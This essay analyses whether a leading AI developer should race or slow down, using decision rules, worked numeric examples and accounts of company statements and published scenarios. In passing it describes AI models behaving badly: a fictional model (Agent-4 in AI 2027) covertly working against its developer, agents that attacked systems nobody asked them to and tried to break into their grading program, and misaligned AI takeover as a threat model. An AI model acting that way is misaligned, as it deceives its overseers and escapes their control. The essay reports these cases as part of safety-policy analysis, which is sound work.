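The worked example favours racing with the same losses and equal odds of a long and a short lead. In that example, a leader that slows with a short lead is certain to lose its place to a more dangerous rival, whereas in the model it may still win, and a pause removes all the risk. Both of the model's assumptions help the case for pausing, and the second is hard to believe for a pause of a few months.

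Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These suggest that more people take the danger seriously, but they do not show whether any government puts *C* at 1 or at 10. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the triple-risk paper, so the three are not independent support for the same conclusion.

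### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public statement making much the same case. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought trying to solve alignment at that speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That standard puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to race, whereas Anthropic's policy requires clear evidence before the company will delay.

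*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of the researcher's colleagues confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger agreed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

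Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, although he still held shares in OpenAI. His statement is good evidence of what people in the company believe, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to race.

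Coxon also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. If so, Anthropic may be treating its lead as shorter than it is. One former employee's impression doesn't prove this, but staff who fear a reckless rival have an obvious reason to overestimate how close it is. Coxon hoped that American companies would agree on a pace, not simply that Anthropic would stop alone. He also thought that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

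### Stopping after being overtaken

A leader that slows and is overtaken can try to retake first place, which pressures the new leader to hurry, or it can stop racing, which lets the new leader slow down. The forum essay *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues for stopping, because a developer that cannot win should prefer to lose to a rival that has time to be careful.

Stopping is the best choice for the developer behind if four conditions hold:

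- It cannot catch up while both sides continue at their present speeds.
- The leader will not slow so much out of caution that it could be overtaken.
- The developer behind would rather survive under the leader than see AI take over.
- Whoever reaches some threshold first will control the world, so there is no prize for coming second.

The leader should then slow down too if it can tell when the other side starts again, if it could still stay ahead by resuming at that point, and if no new method will let the other side overtake it in the meantime.

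Stopping can be worthwhile for a trailing developer even if the leader probably won't respond. If there is a 20% chance that the leader will pause in response, and a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, stopping reduces the expected risk by two points. The trailing developer gives up nothing by stopping, since it was going to lose anyway.

In the worked example, slowing with a short lead had an expected loss of 45, of which 25 came from the danger of a rival in front. If the overtaken leader stopped and the rival then took enough care to cut its own risk from 25% to 5%, the total would fall to 25, only 5 more than the loss from racing. If there were a 50% chance that the rival responded this way, the expected loss would be 35.

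The conditions are hard to meet among American companies. First place changes hands every few months, so a company that has just lost it has good reason to think it can regain the lead. There are also several companies in the race, and all those behind the leader would have to stop. The conditions are easier to meet late in the race, when one developer has pulled far ahead and everyone can see it. They also require first place to be decisive, so a developer that stops because it cannot win does so when being overtaken harms it most.

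In a note added to *Pause from behind losing heroically* in May 2026, the author largely abandoned this argument, writing that takeoff may not be smooth enough for events to unfold this way and that a short pause seems nowhere near long enough to solve alignment. The second doubt applies to every argument for slowing. A leader that pauses for four months and learns little has given up that time for almost nothing. But a pause can be worthwhile without solving alignment, for instance if it gives a company time to find a serious flaw in a model before release.

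### A more reckless rival

Those who favour racing reply that a rival that takes the lead may be less careful. In the worked example, when the lead is short, slowing is better than racing only if the loss from being overtaken, plus 100 times the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe, is less than 20. If the loss from being overtaken is 20, this is impossible. If it is only 5, the rival's risk must be below 15%, which is lower than the leader's own risk would have been in a race. So even if being overtaken is survivable, that is not enough to justify slowing. The leader also needs either a reason to think that the rival will take more care once nobody is pressing it, or enough confidence that its own lead is long to accept the loss if it is wrong.

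Rendall and colleagues accept that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They propose sharing the results of safety research with reckless developers to make them safer, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would work best for methods that are cheap and do not slow development, because a rival in a hurry might ignore a method that delayed it by three months.

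Another objection is that one company's restraint may barely change the total risk. A commenter on the forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and probably does little about the wider race. Suppose five developers each add an independent 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 23%, and it falls to about 19% if one developer stops completely. The company that stops bears all the losses from stopping, while everyone shares the benefit.

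In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative scoring, racing is the better choice for a developer whose rival is certain to race whatever happens, although they note that the scores may understate how much worse extinction is than defeat. They argue for holding back because no rival is certain to race, and because a developer that holds back makes others less likely to race. Holding back has this effect only if the rival notices that the leader has slowed and does not treat the slowdown as a chance to overtake.

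## The case for spending part of a lead, or slowing only together with rivals

A leader that can't delay long enough to finish all its safety work without losing its lead can still delay for part of that lead, and it doesn't need its rivals' agreement to do so. If it thinks it is eight months ahead, it can delay for two and still be first even if the real lead is only three. It can also offer to delay for much longer than its lead would allow, provided that its rivals do the same, but they can refuse.

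### How much of a lead to spend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he saw "no options", because the United States would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination.

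In Amodei's example, the leader spends a quarter of its lead. CAISI estimated in the spring that America led China by about eight months, and a quarter of that is two months. Zhang Yaqin's October estimate was two or three months, which would make a quarter only two or three weeks. But a fixed fraction is just a rule of thumb, because the right amount depends on how unsure the leader is of its lead and how much each extra month of safety work achieves.

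Suppose the delay in the worked example is four months and the first month of safety work does the most good. One month cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 14%, two months cut it to 10%, three months to 7%, and four months to 5%. The leader's best guess is that it is four months ahead, but it knows the lead may be shorter. If its rival overtakes it, the leader's expected loss is 45, as before.

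| Delay | Risk of catastrophe if the leader stays ahead | Chance that the lead is too short | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | None | 20 |
| One month | 14% | 5% | 15.6 |
| Two months | 10% | 10% | 13.5 |
| Three months | 7% | 25% | 16.5 |
| Four months | 5% | 50% | 25 |

A leader choosing only between a four-month delay and no delay would race, but a two-month delay is better than either. Extending the delay to a third month would reduce the leader's loss by 3 units if the lead were long enough, or by 2.25 units on average. But it would also add a 15% chance of losing 35 more units, which would increase the loss by 5.25 units on average.

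If the leader knew that its lead was slightly over four months, it would delay for all four and expect to lose only 5. It keeps two months in reserve only because it is unsure. The less certain its estimate, the larger the reserve should be, and a leader with no idea of its lead may not be able to delay safely at all.

The case for a short delay depends more on the odds than on the value of first place. With these odds, delaying for one month is better than racing unless the total loss from being overtaken exceeds 134, which is more than the loss from a catastrophe that is sure to happen. But racing becomes the better choice if the chance that the lead is under a month rises above about 19%. That chance is probably lower than 19% for an American government comparing itself with China, but may well be higher for an American company comparing itself with the next American company.

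The table also assumes that a little safety work does some good. This is reasonable for testing, where the first weeks may turn up the worst faults, but less reasonable for a research project that is useless until it is finished. If the risk stayed at 20% until the fourth month, a two-month delay would have an expected loss of 22.5, and the leader would do better to race.

### What two published plans do with the time

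*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a leader with very little lead to spend. In autumn 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its newest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research, and the safety team finds circumstantial evidence that the model is working against the company. A pause could hand the lead to China. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and in the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

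OpenBrain uses the time to bring in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work, catch the copies contradicting one another and shut the model down. The company goes back to an older model and builds a new one, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December the two companies have models of similar capability.

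OpenBrain has therefore spent its whole lead. It is ahead again by February 2028 because the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, which slow Chinese progress by 40%, also help.

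A leader that can count on such a reserve has room to misjudge its lead. But only a state can seize computing power this way, and a company that spent two months of its lead without government help would have lost first place. The scenario is also weak evidence that two months would be enough, since Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write an ending in which humans stay in control. They say they are not recommending this ending, although they think slowing was the better of the two choices.

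The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does describe what they would recommend. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway acceleration of AI by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. The "A" comes from a set of plans, A to D, that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has drawn up for different degrees of willingness to act. Plan D is for a safety team that cannot stop its own company from going ahead.

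Plan C comes closest to the position of a leader acting alone. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes it as a plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company keeps making its models more capable until they can automate both AI research and technical safety research. It then stops and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy before handing them management of further development.

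The argument for waiting is that more capable models do more safety research in a month, so the company gets more research from each month of its lead if it spends that month late. But if it waited too long, its models would be harder to control, and people could not check their work fast enough to benefit from it. The company keeps part of the lead in reserve because the AI systems that take over will also need time to build their successors carefully while competitors catch up. The company may also have misjudged its lead, which is a separate reason for a reserve, and a company that accepts both reasons should hold back more.

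Plan C allows for an earlier slowdown in some cases. A company with an unusually long lead has time for one pause before the threshold and another at it. Weak security is another reason to slow early. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying leaked American models and methods, they slow down when the Americans do, so the delay uses up almost none of the lead. American companies could then move at the pace China would manage by itself and save the rest of their lead for later.

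The drawback of waiting is that a leader unsure of its lead must race in the meantime, then judge its lead correctly when an error would do the most harm. A three-month pause would be safe for most leads in the range from one to 12 months, but not for the shortest. Plan C also offers little safety even when everything goes as intended. Its description calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", because a few months is too little time. The description also predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably than the plan requires.

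### Slowing only if rivals slow

A joint delay removes much of the need to estimate the lead. If the leader and all its close rivals delay for four months, the lead is the same size at the end, whether it was one month or nine. The leader still has to know who its close rivals are and whether they are keeping to the agreement. If even one rival is outside the agreement, or the leader has overlooked one, the leader again needs to estimate its lead.

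Anthropic moved towards this position in June 2026, when its research body, the Anthropic Institute, said the company would slow down if others verifiably did. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai says Anthropic proposed that the leading laboratories slow or pause the training of frontier models together, within strict limits, to gain time for safety work. As evidence of the speed of progress, Anthropic cited the length of task that models could handle, which was doubling about every four months and had risen from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours.

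The following month, employees across the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

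The statement calls for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. People with very different fears can therefore easily sign it, and a leader loses little by supporting it. But it does not specify what the leader should do until the tools for slowing down exist. A company that promises to slow only if others do will race until they agree, so if every company makes that promise and none moves first, they will all race.

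### Amodei's essay of September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He abandoned part of that position on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

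Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

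When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak models of the day. He believes they can learn a great deal from current models. If slowing gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles the argument in Plan C that time is more valuable once models are capable.

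A year or two is longer than the American lead over China on nearly every estimate from 2026, and far longer than one American company's lead over another. No leader could spend that much time by itself. Amodei accordingly proposed three steps, and only the first is something a company can do alone:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
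- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Puel notes that no laboratory had previously promised to act without coordination, but calls the measures modest. Outside evaluators may make Anthropic more careful, but they do not require it to give up any of its lead. The part of the plan that would do so still depends on what others do, much as it does in the company's scaling policy.

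If China does not slow down, Amodei wants to hold it back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He had argued earlier, in his ChinaTalk interview, that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that export controls do the second. Such controls could lengthen the American lead without making American developers hurry, and the developers could spend some of the extra months on safety.

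The plan is coherent, and it gives the democracies something to do if Beijing refuses to cooperate. But they would still have to judge the size of their lead. If they slow together while China does not, they can delay only for as long as that lead allows, and they would need to keep some of it in reserve in case the controls worked less well than expected. If the controls added four months to the lead and the democracies used two of them to slow down, they would gain far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

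Amodei restated the position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He still wanted developers to slow down enough to be safe, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company has already given up parts of its lead and kept or regained first place, which would support the middle view, but this is its chief executive's own account.

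Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its decision to continue therefore depends heavily on his confidence that somebody can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

### A limit on capability instead of a delay

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

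A shared limit can let rivals catch up with the leader, unlike a delay of the same length for everyone. Suppose the leader is five months ahead when it reaches a limit and needs six months to show that its safeguards are good enough. Its rival reaches the same limit a month before the leader can move on, so the leader has used up its entire lead. But it has not fallen behind, because the rival must also pass the test before going further. As long as every rival accepts the limit, the leader can stop safely without knowing the size of its lead, but it must be willing to let the others catch up.

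Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

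If Kaplan is right, a leader that honestly observed the limit could stop while a rival kept improving its models in ways the measure did not capture. The rival would then overtake the leader without either company formally breaking the agreement. Kaplan objects to the measure, not to limits as such, and his offer to collaborate suggests that the two companies agree more on the principle than on how to carry it out.

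### Whose lead the plans protect

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, answered the companies' appeals by saying that they are already free to slow down. He has a point about short delays, since a leader confident that it is several months ahead can give up one or two of those months without anyone's agreement, and a company that believes its own warnings has a reason to do so. His answer is less convincing for a delay of a year, because a company that took one alone would probably lose first place and reduce the total risk only slightly. Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination among companies face legal obstacles and need government support, so the companies are not yet free to coordinate in every way they might want.

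Others doubt the leader's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. An equal delay would keep the competitors in the same order, which suits the leader. But he reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, responded favourably. They would have little reason to welcome a plan that only kept them behind, although they also lose nothing by saying they favour it.

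Chinese commentators made the same complaint about the United States. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The state-owned *Global Times* carried these remarks, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese developers think. Xiang still describes the plan accurately, since Amodei does want both cooperation and a longer lead.

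The model by Roussel and colleagues implies that widening the gap makes a joint pause less attractive to the state behind, whose agreement the leader needs. A government that expects China to refuse anyway should keep the export controls and spend part of the lead they give it. One that thinks China might agree has to consider whether a few extra months of lead are worth more than the chance of a joint slowdown lasting a year or longer, and whether it would relax some controls in exchange.

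That decision depends on how bad it would be for China to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a small advantage would not lead to domination, the United States could spend most of its lead, or offer China terms that let it catch up, and lose relatively little if it had misjudged the gap.

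## Expected value, worst case and regret as rules for the choice

Two leaders can agree on every number in the worked example and still choose differently if one goes by averages and the other guards against the worst case. In that example, racing leads to a loss of 20 whether the lead is long or short, while slowing leads to a loss of 5 if the lead is long and 45 if it is short. A leader using the expected-value rule chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. A leader using maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A leader using minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

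### Expected value and the break-even probability

If *p* is the probability that the lead is short, the expected loss from slowing is

5 × (1 − *p*) + 45 × *p* = 5 + 40*p*.

Racing has an expected loss of 20. Racing and slowing have equal expected losses when *p*, the leader's estimate of the chance that its lead is short, is 0.375. A leader following the expected-value rule should slow if *p* is below this break-even probability and race if it is above.

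The leader can also work this out from the costs of its two possible errors. Let *A* be what racing loses against slowing when the lead is long, and *B* what slowing loses against racing when the lead is short. The expected costs of the two errors are equal when (1 − *p*) × *A* = *p* × *B*, so

break-even probability = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Here *A* is 20 − 5, or 15, and *B* is 45 − 20, or 25, which again gives 15/40. The break-even probability depends only on these differences, so it would stay the same if a careless third developer added 10 to every loss in the example.

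| Change to the worked example | *A* | *B* | Slow if the chance of a short lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
| Being overtaken costs 5, not 20 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Being overtaken costs 100, as much as a catastrophe | 15 | 105 | 12.5% |
| Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, not 20% | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| A rival in front is as careful as a leader that slows | 15 | 5 | 75% |

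Critics usually object that the expected-value rule turns guesses into a firm answer. The table supports this objection, because well-informed people disagree about whether racing carries a 10% or a 30% risk, and that difference alone moves the threshold from one in eight to five in eight. Farber says cost-benefit analysis in government works poorly when nobody can put a number on the chance of a catastrophe, and gives runaway AI as an example. But he also warns that leaving such catastrophes out could seriously skew the analysis.

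One reply is that a leader can check how wrong its guesses would have to be to change its choice. A leader that puts the chance of a short lead at 10% should slow on every line of the table, and one that puts it at 80% should race on every line. The guesses matter most when the leader's estimate falls between these two values, as it probably does for many real leaders.

Another reply, which Milton Friedman took from the statistician Leonard Savage, is that nobody can avoid probabilities, because people's choices reveal how likely they think things are. On this view, a leader that accepts the losses in the example and races is acting as if the chance of a short lead were at least 37.5%. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, disagrees. He defends the idea of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible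 outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, he argues, but this does not mean the odds are known or that anyone ought to act on them.

A leader in that position might treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein thinks this is essentially arbitrary, and the worked example shows why. Suppose the leader is considering a four-month delay. Its choice depends on how it divides the possible leads, even though nothing about the rival changes. If it divides them into under four months and over four months, a short lead has a 50% chance and the leader should race. If it divides them into under four months, four to eight, and over eight, the chance is one in three and the leader should slow.

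### The cost implied by "clear evidence"

A leader can also start with how sure of its lead it wants to be before it slows, then use the break-even formula to work out how bad being overtaken would have to be for that standard to minimise expected loss.

Suppose the "clear evidence" Anthropic requires before its promise to delay takes effect means 95% confidence that its lead is long. The company would then slow only when the chance of a short lead was 5% or less. For 5% to be the break-even probability, *B* must be 19 times *A*, or 285. Five of those units come from the rival being more dangerous than a racing leader, so the loss from being overtaken must itself be 280, nearly three times the loss from a catastrophe.

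| Confidence in a long lead that the leader requires before slowing | Cost of being overtaken that would justify it (a catastrophe costs 100) |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 20 |
| 75% | 40 |
| 90% | 130 |
| 95% | 280 |
| 99% | 1,480 |

Few people who worry about human extinction would say that coming second is three times worse. Some people who worry about losing a war might say so, but they would be thinking of a country coming second rather than a company.

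The implied cost of being overtaken is lower if the delay would achieve little. Suppose four months of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 20% to 17%. Then *A* is 3, and a 95% standard makes sense once being overtaken costs 52. A company may therefore set a very demanding standard because it has little faith in what it could do with the time, rather than because it greatly fears losing first place, although that fear is easier to defend in public.

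A defender of the clause can answer that a company can use different standards for making binding promises and for acting. Breaking a public promise harms a company, so it will promise to delay only where it is almost sure that it would want to, and it can still delay in other cases. Anthropic describes its commitments on competitors as "necessarily high-level and limited". If the company put the chance of a short lead at 20%, the clause would not oblige it to delay, but slowing would have an expected loss of 13 against 20 for racing, so its managers could still choose to slow. The figure of 280 describes Anthropic's view of second place only if the company delays solely when the clause requires it.

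This distinction is sound, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic could not easily escape the promise. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. A promise the company can revise binds it less, so the company has less reason to demand near-certainty before the promise applies. The real test is whether Anthropic ever delays a model for safety when the clause does not require it to.

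### Maximin and the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case approach, known as maximin, in the mid-20th century for decisions with unknown odds. *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle, 2015) describes it as an extremely risk-averse or pessimistic standard. In the worked example, the worst outcome is a loss of 20 from racing and 45 from slowing, so a leader following maximin races.

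A leader that follows maximin would race even if being overtaken added no loss of its own, because a rival in front would still bring an expected loss of 25. It would also race if it were 99% sure that its lead was long, although slowing would then have an expected loss of 5.4. Better evidence about the rival would change its choice only by ruling out a short lead altogether. Maximin therefore gives the strongest support for precautionary racing, since the leader will accept any loss up to that of the worst case to insure against a short lead.

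Whether maximin favours slowing depends on how the leader divides up the outcomes. Many would expect it to, because maximin is usually thought of as a cautious rule and a catastrophe is the worst outcome in the example. But the losses of 20 and 45 are averages that treat the length of the lead as unknown and the chance of a catastrophe as known, so they include only 20% or 25% of the catastrophe's full loss of 100.

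If the leader counts the catastrophe itself as an outcome, racing can end in a loss of 100. Slowing can too, because safety work reduces the risk to 5%, not to zero. The leader could also slow, be overtaken and then suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. If it adds those two losses together, the total is 120, and maximin still favors racing. If it thinks first place is worthless after a catastrophe, the worst case is 100 for both choices, and maximin favors neither. Either way, maximin leaves out the reduction in risk from 20% to 5%, which is the whole reason for slowing.

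*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) illustrates a related difficulty with a choice between two gambles. The first pays either nothing or *n*, and the second pays either 1/*n* or 1. Someone following maximin always takes the second, because its worst outcome is better than nothing. If *n* is a billion, they give up a possible billion to guarantee a billionth. Rawls replies that such extreme choices cannot arise when people are choosing the basic principles of a society, which is the purpose he had in mind for the rule. An AI leader has no such assurance. If racing meant a loss of 20 either way, and slowing meant a loss of 5 with a long lead and 20.1 with a short one, a leader following maximin would race to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.1, and would give up a possible saving of 15.

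Economists have often said that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure Knightian uncertainty, where a person has no probabilities to work with. The objection usually rests on examples in which the bad outcome has a tiny probability, such as one in a million, and a person without probabilities cannot know that it is tiny. But he also thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and the leader does not face it. The leader knows little about its rivals, but benchmark results, release dates and the history of past gaps make some leads much more plausible than others.

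### When a worst-case rule is defensible

Rawls himself did not recommend maximin for general use. As Sunstein recounts, he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones available.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

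In *A Theory of Justice*, people choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will have in society. Rawls argues that they have little reason to gamble, because his two principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, while other principles might allow serious losses of liberty.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on these conditions in his 2006 essay *A Core Precautionary Principle*, which Sunstein quotes at length. Gardiner imagines a person choosing between two options. With the first, the person either gets $100 or is shot. With the second, the person gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who has no idea of the probabilities should take the second option, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner concludes that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He thinks they hold for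 climate change, where the harm may be catastrophic and the cost of preventing it is manageable.

The leader's choice is harder to fit to these conditions. It only partly meets the first, because the leader has some evidence about its lead. As for the second, a leader that slows may give up first place, and one that races gives up the chance to reduce its risk from 20% to 5%. Almost everyone in the dispute cares a good deal about at least one of these losses.

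The third condition causes the most trouble. Gardiner's advice works because the worst outcome of the second option is a slap. If somebody else might shoot a person who chose that option, both options could end in a shooting, and the person would have to ask which shooting was more likely. The leader is in roughly this situation. If it races, it may cause a catastrophe, and if it slows, its rival may cause one.

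The conditions fit a joint slowdown much better, since no rival gains on the leader and the main drawback is that the benefits of AI arrive a few months late. Someone who considers that delay minor and has no idea how likely a catastrophe is could accept Gardiner's argument. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases in AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth and health. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a delay of a few months.

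Leaders may also disagree about which outcome is worst. A leader who thinks a catastrophe far-fetched and Chinese domination intolerable could use Gardiner's argument to justify racing, while one who thinks a lost lead recoverable could use it to justify slowing down. Each has made the choice before applying the rule, by treating one of the two dangers as minor.

### Precautions with risks of their own

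The same difficulty affects the precautionary principle in general. Governments agreed on a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, arguing that the proponent of a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

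Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version like Wingspread's "leads in no direction at all". Both regulating and not regulating can cause harm, so a government that refused every potentially harmful option would have none left. Opponents and supporters of racing can both appeal to the principle. Jacob Coxon's demand for extraordinary confidence before racing puts the burden of proof on those who want to race, as Wingspread would. A supporter of precautionary racing can draw on Rio's version to reply that uncertainty about how close the rival is is no reason to delay protecting the lead.

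Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they look at some of the risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits may push an AI leader towards racing. Being overtaken would feel like losing the first place it already holds, while a lower risk of catastrophe would feel like a gain it might forgo. Its staff also see rivals release new models every few weeks, but they have never seen an AI catastrophe. The same habits may push members of the public the other way if they know AI mainly from films and warnings.

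*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* discusses the philosopher Neil Manson's more extreme form of the objection. If the mere possibility of disaster justifies a precaution, people should believe in God to avoid eternal punishment. But for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe for that reason. In the same way, a precaution against any imaginable catastrophe might bring on another one.

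The common answer is to consider only credible threats. Gardiner limits his principle to "realistic" outcomes, and Hopster lists similar limits from other philosophers, including one that Henry Shue called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Such limits exclude threats like vengeful gods, but they help the leader less, because a lost lead and a catastrophe are both credible. Sunstein adds that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves a judgement about its probability, so even a worst-case rule requires some judgement of probabilities.

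*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture people's intuitions about precaution better than a single rule does, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A leader might likewise keep a reserve, increase its monitoring and prepare to stop without settling on a general principle, but these practices do not determine how large the reserve should be.

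A compromise is to give the worst case extra weight without letting it alone decide the choice. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports rules of this kind, and argues that a dislike of risk justifies them better than a dislike of unknown probabilities. For example, a leader that puts the chance of a short lead at 25% expects to lose 15 by slowing. If it judges slowing by a weighted average of that expected loss and the worst-case loss of 45, it will slow when the worst case gets less than a sixth of the weight and race when it gets more. The leader no longer has to race on a 1% chance of a short lead, but it now has to choose a weight, and two careful leaders could choose differently.

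### Minimax regret

*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits the idea of regret to Savage in 1951 and defines it as how far a policy falls short of the one that would have been best with full knowledge. In the worked example, the largest regret from racing is *A*, or 15, and the largest from slowing is *B*, or 25, so a leader who follows minimax regret would race.

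Minimax regret and maximin agree here, but they would lead to different choices if the loss from being overtaken were 5 instead of 20. Slowing with a short lead would then mean a loss of 30 and a regret of 10. That regret is less than the 15 from racing with a long lead, so a leader following minimax regret would slow. A leader following maximin would still race, because the worst-case loss is 20 from racing and 30 from slowing.

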